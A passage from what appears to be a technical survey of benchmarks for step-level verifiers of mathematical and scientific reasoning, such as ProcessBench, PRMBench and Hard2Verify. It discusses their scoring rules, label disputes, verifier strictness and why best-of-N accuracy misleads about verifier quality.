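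Later papers choose the cut-off in other ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tunes it on MATH, which favours the MATH score instead of the GSM8K score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) fixes it at 0.5. This needs no labelled examples, but a PRM whose scores are all too high will miss errors even if it ranks the steps well. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, sets aside 40 labelled solutions per subject for tuning and leaves them out of the test. This is the cleanest approach because the solutions used to set the cut-off are not scored with it.

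*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses GSM8K to choose both the cut-off and the rule it applies to. One rule uses the change in score during a step instead of the score at the end of the step. This makes more sense for a value model, whose prediction can be low from the start because the problem is hard. However, choosing between several rules as well as cut-offs gives a model more chances to fit the tuning subset's labels.

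### Results in 2024

The original tests covered PRMs and prompted judges, which Zheng and colleagues call "critic models". These are some of the scores:

| Verifier | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
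| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Judge | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels held up much better on olympiad problems than the other PRMs. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the Monte Carlo labels used to train PRMs such as Math-Shepherd, which depend on the policy that continues the solution and count flawed reasoning as correct if it ends in a right answer. This is plausible, but the PRMs also differ in their base models and training problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

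The judges could reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of their lead. The sampling method also has a large effect. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 with a majority vote over eight answers, but 49.1 with a single answer made by choosing the most likely token each time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, reached 87.9 with one sampled answer.

### The best scores of 2026

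In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tested four commercial models on all 3,400 solutions and averaged three runs. Sun and colleagues tested other models, and the table gives their results with extended reasoning turned on:

| Verifier | Tested by | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 84.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 84.7 |
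| Claude Opus 5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 84.5 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Sun and colleagues | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Sun and colleagues | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Sun and colleagues | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 79.8 |

The best PRM that Sun and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3.

None of these models matches o1-mini's score from 2024, but the instructions differed, so the scores don't show that newer models are worse at finding mistakes. For example, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a label on every step rather than just the number of the first wrong one. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a coding tool that adds its own instructions. Extended reasoning also affects scores, since GPT-5.5 scored only 72.7 without it.

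The top four scores are too close to rank reliably. With this many solutions, an average in the mid-80s has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, which is larger than the differences between those four scores.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, to verify solutions from PRM800K, and it came close to these scores with 83.0 on ProcessBench. But it trailed the four commercial models by 18 to 23 points on Hard2Verify, a set of much harder problems. ProcessBench therefore no longer separates the strongest verifiers from a small model trained on similar solutions.

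### Noticing an error and locating it

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, scored the same verdicts in three ways. For an erroneous solution, the strictest criterion requires the exact step, the next also accepts a neighbouring step, and the loosest accepts any report of an error. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by majority vote over eight answers:

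| What counts as right on an erroneous solution | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step | 84.7 | 80.3 |
| The exact step or a neighbouring one | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| Any report of an error | 96.2 | 94.2 |

Wu and colleagues found that most of the long-reasoning models they tested had an F1 above 90 on the loosest criterion, and they conclude that ProcessBench is saturated. That conclusion is fair for noticing errors, but not for locating them. Almost half of the difference between the strictest and loosest F1 disappears when a neighbouring step also counts as correct, so many of the wrong answers are steps next to the right one.

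These F1 values aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables, because Wu and colleagues describe their F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the correct solutions, which is closer to the usual definition. If their figures pool all the solutions, the accuracies and F1 values imply that gpt-oss-120b flagged nearly every erroneous solution, located the first error exactly in about 82% of them, and wrongly rejected about a tenth of the correct solutions. Zheng and colleagues' formula, applied to the pooled solutions, would then give about 86 instead of 80.3.

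A model can detect many errors without reading the steps, by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers. If it solved every problem correctly, it would correctly judge whether an error exists in 85% of the 3,400 solutions, but it would miss the 521 flawed solutions with correct final answers. An accuracy of 96.2% therefore requires detecting errors in most of those 521 solutions.

Noticing that something is wrong is enough for removing flawed solutions from a training set, but not for teaching or for penalising individual steps.

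### Labels that experts dispute

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are probably wrong, especially on olympiad problems, and that discarding disputed solutions may have removed the hardest cases. For about a quarter of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, only three of five experts agreed on the label, and a verifier that gives the same answer as the other two is marked wrong.

We can also use the agreement figures to estimate roughly how an expert would score. One expert's label, drawn at random for each solution, would match the final label for about 83% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions and 94% of the correct ones. The average score over all four subsets would be about 91. This estimate is on the high side because each expert's vote helped decide the final label, the experts had reference solutions, and the most disputed cases were removed. The best models are thus close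 to the level at which experts agree with one another, and further gains could partly reflect a better match with the annotators' habits.

One such habit concerns steps that are true but not justified. Suppose a solution to the cosine problem replaced cos 208° with cos 152° "by symmetry". The two values are equal, but a strict reader might want to see the identity that proves it. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

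Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use a stricter rule. They had language models write each proof in ordinary prose and as code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They labeled the first step that Lean could not confirm as the first error, unless a second model judged that only the code was at fault. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on these labels and another on PRM800K, with the same method and number of updates. The Lean-trained verifier did better on four of five benchmarks, but on ProcessBench it scored 74.9, against 83.0 for the PRM800K-trained verifier and 74.3 for the untrained model.

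They think the labelling rule explains most of this gap, since a verifier trained to reject unjustified steps should flag steps too early by ProcessBench's standard. Over three checkpoints of a longer training run, the number of flags before the labelled error did rise, from 158 to 236 to 379. But they didn't test the explanation directly, and only the last two checkpoints share training data.

At least two other explanations are possible. The verifier trained on PRM800K has an advantage regardless of the rule, because the solutions in PRM800K resemble those in ProcessBench. The Lean labels also contain mistakes. When Claude Opus 5 checked 30 flagged steps in each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 in each class to be correct and justified. A verifier trained to reject sound steps would also flag too early. Someone would have to read the early flags to find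 out which explanation is right.

### Strictness

A verifier's two accuracies also depend on how readily it flags errors. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of mistake: accepting a flawed solution (under-critical), rejecting a correct one (over-critical), and picking the wrong step as the first error.

Qwen3-8B made clear errors of two kinds when it judged ProcessBench solutions. In one case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the judge repeated the result without recalculating it. In another, the judge rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because it wasn't clear which side was the length, although the area is the same either way.

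Researchers tested whether they could change a judge model's strictness without retraining it. They compared its internal activations just before it correctly rejected a wrong step with those just before it accepted one. They then added the average difference to the activations at each paragraph break while the model judged new solutions. This made the judge stricter, so it located more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. A similar adjustment towards leniency had the opposite effect.

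Two verifiers with similar ability can therefore score differently. A verifier that locates 90% of errors and accepts 60% of correct solutions scores 72. If a change in strictness brought both figures to 75%, it would score 75. Researchers make this kind of adjustment when they tune a PRM's cut-off, but they usually test prompted judges at whatever strictness the prompt produces, which gives tuned PRMs a small advantage.

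The two types of verifier seem to err in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues tested both on the erroneous solutions in their own benchmark. GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning, flagged a step before the true first error in 41.7% of cases and missed the error in 18.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged a step too early in 16.6% of cases and missed the error in 56.7%. These solutions come from science and logic, so the same pattern may not hold for mathematics.

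Zhou and colleagues also developed a version that adjusts strictness for each solution. It predicts from the activations whether the solution is correct, then makes the judge more lenient if so and stricter if not. With Qwen3-1.7B, this scored 3.7 points higher on ProcessBench than a majority vote over several answers, with a quarter of the computation. This version uses information about each solution that a uniform change in strictness doesn't, so the gain comes from more than a better balance between the two accuracies.

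### Solutions from older models

All twelve models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions answer without a long reasoning phase. Wu and colleagues argue that such models make more elementary mistakes, while newer reasoning models make subtler ones. This is plausible, and gpt-oss-120b's F1 for noticing errors was only 75.4 on OPV-Bench, Wu and colleagues' own set of solutions from stronger models. But OPV-Bench also uses different problems from ProcessBench, so the lower score can't be attributed to the solution writers alone.

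Solutions in ProcessBench are also short, averaging five to nine steps. A reasoning model's draft can run to thousands of words and include failed attempts that the model abandons. The first wrong step may be one that the model later corrected, so finding it would be of little help in judging whether the final argument is sound. Wu and colleagues therefore condense the draft to the steps that lead to the final answer before looking for the first error.

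## What do PRMBench and newer benchmarks test that ProcessBench does not?

In ProcessBench, a verifier only has to find the first wrong step. *PRMBench* (Song, Su et al., 2025) labels every step and sorts the faults by type, so it can show which kinds of fault a verifier misses. It has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. However, most of its faults are artificial, whereas ProcessBench uses mistakes that language models made on their own.

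### Nine categories

Song and colleagues started from correct solutions in PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular kind of fault:

| Group | Category | What the verifier has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Steps that the solution doesn't need |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts an established fact |
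| Soundness | Step consistency | Two steps that contradict each other |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule used where it doesn't hold |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false claim in a very confident tone |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that still looks true |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Nothing, because every step is correct |

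In a solution that adds the numbers from 1 to 40, a step noting that 41 is prime is redundant. A solution that multiplies √−4 by √−9 and gets √36 = 6 violates domain consistency, because the rule √a × √b = √(ab) fails when both numbers are negative. The correct product is −6. A solution that divides both sides of x(x − 2) = 3(x − 2) by x − 2 without considering x = 2 overlooks a condition.

PRMBench's multi-solution category has 165 cases, and the other categories have about 750 each. The multi-solution category tests whether a verifier accepts all the different solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview produced for the same problem. On average, a PRMBench case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty.

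Five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent checked 10% of the cases. They judged whether each edited solution was plausible, whether its fault matched the intended category, and whether it really differed from the original.

### PRMScore

The benchmark's score, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores of the usual kind, each the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One treats correct steps as the class to find and the other treats wrong steps that way:

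$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1\,\text{F1}_{\text{neg}} + w_2\,\text{F1}$$

Song and colleagues say they chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible. Their detailed results fit a weight of 0.5 for each.

For example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of the correct steps and rejected 30.6% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 steps, about 843 are correct and 157 are wrong. The PRM therefore accepts 804 correct steps and rejects 39, and it rejects 48 wrong steps and accepts 109. The two F1 scores are

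$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times 804}{2 \times 804 + 39 + 109} \approx 0.916, \qquad \text{F1}_{\text{neg}} = \frac{2 \times 48}{2 \times 48 + 39 + 109} \approx 0.393,$$

and their average is 65.5%, the same as the published score.

A verifier that accepts every step has an F1 of about 0.915 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, so its PRMScore is about 46, whereas it would score 0 on ProcessBench. The PRMScores that separate a useless verifier from a good one therefore lie mostly between the mid-40s and 100.

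Song and colleagues give random guessing a score of 50 and note that some PRMs do worse. Random guessing does score 50 if it accepts 84% of steps, which is the share that are actually correct, but tossing a coin for each step would score only about 43.

### Results from 2025

| Verifier | Type | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Thinking | Judge | 89.0 | 49.8 | 68.8 |
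| o1-mini | Judge | 86.9 | 55.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 93.8 | 38.7 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 82.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 95.4 | 30.6 | 65.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 88.5 | 42.7 | 65.1 |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 95.5 | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 51.5 | 61.1 | 47.0 |

To save money, Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 cases. None of these models is newer than early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

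Human volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases, 50 from each category. The multi-solution category makes up 11% of that sample but less than 3% of the full benchmark. Strong models score close to 100 on that category, and if people do too, their score on the full benchmark would be somewhat lower.

Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs are biased towards calling steps correct. Most of the table supports this, although Math-Shepherd has the opposite bias and rejects almost half of the correct steps. The bias may come partly from the cut-off that turns scores into verdicts. If 84% of steps are correct, a lenient cut-off gives the highest plain accuracy, even for a PRM that ranks the steps well.

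Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B detected wrong steps more accurately the later the steps came in the solution, while the accuracy of the commercial judges hardly changed with position.

### Is a redundant step an error?

The simplicity categories contain more than a quarter of the faulty steps in PRMBench. A redundant step can be true, and removing it would leave the rest of the solution intact, so a verifier meant to find errors should accept it.

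Many PRMs accept redundant steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected 50.6% of the wrong steps in the empirical soundness category but only 5.4% of the redundant ones. Its non-redundancy score of 50.4 is barely above that of a verifier that accepts everything. This score is weak evidence of how well it finds mistakes, because a PRM that learns only whether steps are correct isn't trained to penalise correct steps for being redundant. Gemini-2-Thinking scored 68.5 in the same category, but as a prompted judge it could follow Song and colleagues' instruction to judge redundancy as well as correctness.

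Detecting redundancy is useful, for example in a reward that discourages padding. But it is a different skill from detecting errors, and the overall PRMScore combines the two.

Even outside the simplicity categories, some of the steps that PRMBench counts as wrong are true. One published case asks for the value of

$$x = \left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right).$$

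The first seven steps correctly reduce this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, although the problem needs a product:

| Step | Claim | True? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | We can use the formula for a sum of sines | No | Wrong |
| 9 | Statement of that formula | Yes | Wrong |
| 10–11 | The formula applied to π/8 and 3π/8 | Yes | Wrong |
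| 12–13 | The sum equals √2 | No, it is about 1.31 | Wrong |
| 14 | This doesn't help us find the product | Yes | Wrong |
| 15 | So x = 1/8 | Yes, but it doesn't follow from the detour | Wrong |
| 16 | The mistake didn't change the value of x | Yes | Correct |

GPT-4o, as a judge, matched 15 of the 16 labels because it rejected everything from step 8 onwards. Gemini-2-Thinking matched only 10. It wrongly accepted steps 12 and 13, but it also lost credit for accepting steps 9, 11 and 14, which are true.

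The case also shows that an inserted error can look unnatural. A model that had really confused the two formulas would be unlikely to write in its last line that the mistake had made no difference. One case can't show how common such problems are, but the volunteers checked whether the whole edit was plausible rather than whether each step was true.

### The same verifiers on both benchmarks

If PRMBench and ProcessBench measured the same ability, they should rank verifiers in roughly the same order. These are the overall scores:

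| Verifier | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |

The best and worst verifiers are the same on both benchmarks, but Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are 0.4 points apart on PRMBench and 31.4 points apart on ProcessBench. Several hypotheses could explain this difference.

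The scoring rule could account for much of the difference. PRMScore gives credit for each step, while ProcessBench gives credit for a correct solution only if the verifier accepts every step. On PRMBench, Skywork accepts 88.5% of correct steps and the Qwen model accepts 95.4%. If these rates held on ProcessBench and verdicts on different steps were independent, Skywork would accept a correct seven-step solution 43% of the time (0.885⁷) and the Qwen model 72% of the time. The 7-point gap per step would become a 29-point gap per solution. This fits the earlier finding that a looser cut-off helped Skywork on olympiad problems mostly because it accepted more correct solutions.

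The problems also differ. PRMBench uses the same kind of problems as the MATH subset of ProcessBench, while half of ProcessBench's overall score comes from olympiad problems. Skywork scored 53.6 on the MATH subset, much higher than on the two olympiad subsets but still far below the Qwen model's overall 73.5, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Skywork handled redundancy better than the Qwen model. It rejected 24.2% of the redundant steps and the Qwen model rejected 3.5%, which gave them scores of 56.4 and 49.0 in that category. However, the two are also close on soundness, where redundancy plays no part. PRMBench-STEM, a companion set of 5,504 cases from biology, chemistry and physics, scores soundness separately. Skywork scored 75.0, 70.1 and 71.9 in the three subjects, and the Qwen model scored 73.2, 71.6 and 72.6.

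Skywork might detect inserted errors more easily than natural ones. Testing this would require inserted and natural errors in solutions to the same problems, labelled by the same rule.

The Skywork score is also less certain than it looks, because some tables in Song and colleagues' paper still give an older PRMScore of 36.2. In that older result, Skywork accepted only 30.1% of correct steps and rejected 79.7% of wrong ones. A different cut-off or a change in how the test code reads the PRM's output could produce such a shift. Anyone comparing Skywork with another PRM needs to check which score the comparison uses.

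### Errors by reasoning pattern

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses errors inserted by GPT-4o, but groups them by the step's purpose: restating the problem, splitting it into parts, gathering relevant facts, drawing a conclusion, checking earlier work or combining results. The benchmark has 2,995 flawed solutions, with 20 types of error across these six categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the cases, and on a tenth of them its decisions matched those of human annotators 93.3% of the time.

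The best PRM, from the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM family, scored 68.0 overall, while Skywork-PRM-7B scored 43.6. The gap between the two families is again large, even though the errors here are artificial. This counts against the idea that artificial errors alone explain why the two families score similarly on PRMBench. But whatever caused Skywork's older score of 36.2 may have affected this result too.

The benchmark adds coverage of planning mistakes. In one example, the plan for solving a differential equation, given in step 2, leaves out the substitution that would fix the constant C, so C stays unknown and the final answer is wrong. The PRM accepted step 2 but flagged step 5, where the result was visibly wrong. The scores show a similar pattern. ReasonEval-7B scored 50.9 on both types of error in restating the problem, where the first error comes at step 1.5 on average. It scored between 68.7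 and 78.2 on the four types of error in combining results, which come at step 7.2 on average.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, explain why forward checking misses such errors. A forward verifier reads from the start and checks whether each step follows from the text before it. A flawed step can pass this test if the problem only shows when a later step uses its result. They prove that no rule based only on this test can always find the earliest point where two neighbouring steps fail to fit together. Their method therefore also checks whether each step is a valid basis for the next one, then searches backward for the likely source of the error.

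This matters more as reasoning gets longer, because a mistake can be further from its first visible effect. DeltaBench, a benchmark for long chains of reasoning, also tests whether a model can find the earliest error. Wang and colleagues cite DeltaBench and ProcessBench as evidence that this is hard even for strong PRMs and prompted judges.

### Hard problems and natural errors

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hard2Verify* that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the answers. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier can't rely on knowing the final result. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, and marked 42% of them wrong.

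The labelling rule is stricter than ProcessBench's. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, depends on an earlier mistake, or uses a result without enough justification. By this standard, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 answers were entirely correct.

One of the three tasks is the same as in ProcessBench, with the same formula for the score:

| Verifier | First-error score on Hard2Verify |
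|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had scored 58.0. The drop from these scores could come from the harder problems, the stronger models that wrote the answers, or the stricter rule, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

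Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as well below random guessing, which they put at 50. That baseline is for guessing whether something is right or wrong, but this task requires naming the exact step. A guesser that reports an error half the time and then picks one of about nine steps at random would score about 10. The larger Qwen model scores well above that level, but Skywork does not.

Weak judges fail mostly because they accept almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. Human annotators caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step.

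Scores also depend on how the question is asked. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to label every step and took the first step marked wrong as the answer, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

More reasoning before the verdict also helped. When labelling every step, gpt-oss-20b scored 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting and 70.9 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 answers at the lowest setting barely improved the score.

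Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models judge its own answers. For most problems, the share of steps the model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a model that accepted every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as it had written correctly, so even slight skill at spotting errors could produce this result.

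### Condensed answers from reasoning models

OPV-Bench, from Wu and colleagues, covers a wider range of difficulty, from school to undergraduate mathematics. It contains about 2,200 solutions by strong reasoning models, with expert labels for the first error. The experts labeled summaries that DeepSeek-V3 wrote of the models' long drafts, so the benchmark tests whether a verifier can check a reasoning model's final argument, but not whether it can follow the abandoned attempts in the draft. The labels may also not match the draft if the summary repaired or introduced a mistake.

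The two benchmarks rank the verifiers differently. With credit only for the exact step, gpt-oss-120b had an F1 of 80.3 on ProcessBench and 64.1 on OPV-Bench, while OPV-32B, the verifier that Wu and colleagues trained, scored 76.8 and 74.7. Part of OPV-32B's lead on OPV-Bench may come from its training on solutions that were summarized and annotated in the same way as the benchmark's. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model it started from, scored 71.1 on OPV-Bench before that training, so the training can't explain why gpt-oss-120b did so much worse there.

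### Errors in research mathematics

*Hard2Verify* and OPV-Bench test only whether a verifier can locate the error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces two test sets built from research mathematics, and the smaller one also tests whether the verifier gives the right reason.

The larger set, ArxivMathGradingBench, has 100 papers whose authors later announced a correction to a particular lemma, theorem or proposition, with 109 errors in all. These are natural errors that experts missed. The labels are incomplete because a paper may contain other mistakes that nobody has reported. Finding one of those counts as a false alarm, so a verifier's measured precision is a lower bound.

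In the main test, Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini read each paper eight times and pooled everything it flagged. It found about 60% of the known errors, compared with about 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify with the same number of readings.

The smaller set, FirstProofGradingBench, contains 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Each proof was refereed by 2 or 3 mathematicians, who found 24 distinct errors across the set. A verifier has to quote the faulty passage and explain the error, and GPT-5.5 judges whether the explanation matches a referee's.

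GPT-5.5 as an ordinary judge found 54% of the errors in one reading. It found 66% when it first rewrote the proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checked each module separately. In both cases, about 76% of the errors it flagged were real. The set contains only 24 errors, so the improvement is about three more errors found, which is weak evidence for the method. The set is useful mainly for its scoring rule, which gives a verifier no credit for choosing the right passage for a bad reason.

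### Outside mathematics

PRMBench-STEM uses the same kind of inserted faults as PRMBench. Song and colleagues report that PRMs do worse on it, but the strongest one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, did better. It scored between 71.1 and 73.7 in the three sciences, compared with 68.2 on PRMBench.

PRMScore depends on how common errors are, so neither comparison is reliable. About 37% of the steps in PRMBench-STEM are wrong, compared with 16% in PRMBench. A verifier that accepts every step would score about 39 on the first and 46 on the second. Comparing verifiers on the same set avoids this problem.

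*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) requires the verifier to process audio as well as text. Six models answered questions about speech, music and other sounds, producing 3,872 chains of reasoning with 23,497 steps. Two commercial models labelled the steps. People spot-checked the chains where these two agreed and reviewed the rest.

About 41% of the steps are wrong, most commonly because the model describes a sound that isn't in the recording or misses one that is. The first error usually comes at step 2 or 3, soon after the model describes the recording. Such an error can be consistent with the rest of the text, so a verifier given only the text can't detect it.

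The labels also treat steps after the first error differently from the labels in the mathematics benchmarks. ProcessBench leaves these steps unlabelled, and Hard2Verify marks a step wrong if it depends on a mistake. Zhao and colleagues mark a later step wrong if it makes a new mistake, relies on an earlier one as fact or reinforces it. They accept a step that is valid in its immediate context, even if an earlier step was wrong. The same verdicts on the same chain could therefore score differently under each rule.

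Gemini-3-Flash had the highest overall score of the 11 models tested, well ahead of the open models. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter version, so size alone didn't determine the ranking. Models that were better at answering the questions also weren't always better at judging the reasoning.

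## Why does best-of-N accuracy mislead about a verifier's quality?

Best-of-N accuracy needs only problems with known final answers, not expensive step labels, so researchers relied on it for years to compare PRMs. It directly measures how well a verifier picks one answer from several, but a verifier can do this well even if it can't tell sound steps from wrong ones.

### The procedure and its baselines

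For each problem, the policy writes N answers. The verifier scores every step, and a rule such as the product or the minimum turns the step scores into one score per answer. The tester keeps the answer with the highest score and checks its final result. If S_{m,i} is the score of answer i to problem m, and R_{m,i} is 1 if its final result is right and 0 if not, then over M problems

$$\text{best-of-}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_{m,\,i^*(m)}, \qquad i^*(m) = \arg\max_i S_{m,i}.$$

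Best-of-N accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the N. Choosing an answer at random gives pass@1, the policy's average accuracy with a single answer. Majority voting, or maj@N, is a harder baseline to beat, and it needs no verifier because it takes the most common final result.

If each answer is right with probability 0.25, independently of the others, then pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, while random choice gives 25%. With real policies, a verifier can improve accuracy much less. On the primary-school problems of GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team measured a maj@8 of 96.7% and a pass@8 of 98.1%, so even a perfect verifier would beat majority voting by only 1.4 points.

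Best-of-N accuracy depends only on which answer the verifier scores highest, not on the order of the other answers, the size of the scores or how scores compare between problems. The earlier critic that predicts only each prompt's success rate has an explained variance of 0.64, but it gives all eight candidates for a prompt the same score, so it selects answers no better than random choice.

### A problem on which a perfect verifier loses

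Suppose eight candidate solutions add the numbers from 1 to 40, and all eight wrongly count 40 pairs. Six of them reach the wrong total, 1,640. The other two then use the formula from memory and reach the right total, 820.

An ideal step-level verifier rejects all eight solutions, because each contains a false step. Since their scores are equal, it chooses at random and picks a correct answer 25% of the time. A scorer that ignores the steps and gives a high score to any solution ending in 820 picks a correct answer every time. Majority voting picks 1,640, which is wrong. Best-of-8 accuracy therefore ranks the scorer that checks no reasoning above the verifier that judged every solution correctly.

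The ideal verifier loses only on problems where every candidate with the right answer contains an error. If even one candidate is sound from start to finish, its final answer is right and the ideal verifier picks it. Suppose half of the solutions that reach the right answer on hard problems contain an error, roughly the rate in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, and the errors are independent. With one right candidate, the ideal verifier has no sound candidate to pick half the time. With four, this happens one time in 16. Best-of-N accuracy therefore penalizes good judgement most on problems that the policy rarely solves.

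### Four training sets, two rankings

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on four sets of labels, starting each from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 accuracy over seven mathematics and science benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and the product of the step scores as the answer score:

| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench |
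|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The four PRMs' best-of-8 scores span only 1.6 points, while their ProcessBench scores span 27.6. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored highest on best-of-8, but one trained on human labels scored highest on ProcessBench. On best-of-8, none of the four reached the 66.2% accuracy of majority voting, and all were far below the pass@8 of 74.7%.

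The human labels cover fewer solutions, written by a different policy for different problems, so they differ from the other labels in more than their source. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in their labels. Switching from Monte Carlo labels to a judge's labels raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4 points and lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.6 points.

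The contrast is even sharper for Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model that gives each finished answer a single score. It reached 68.9% on best-of-8, almost level with the 69.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. To test it on ProcessBench, the researchers had it score each partial solution separately, and it got 38.9, about half the PRM's 78.3. The best-of-8 results alone would suggest that the two models are nearly interchangeable.

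### How large must a gap be?

Two verifiers that choose from the same answers differ only on problems where one picks a right answer and the other a wrong one. If this happens on a share q of n problems, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about

$$\sqrt{q/n}.$$

When q is 10%, a difference on a 500-problem benchmark must exceed two standard errors, or 2.8 points, to be distinguished from chance. The threshold is 0.9 points on 5,000 problems and more than 11 points on the 30 problems of one year's AIME.

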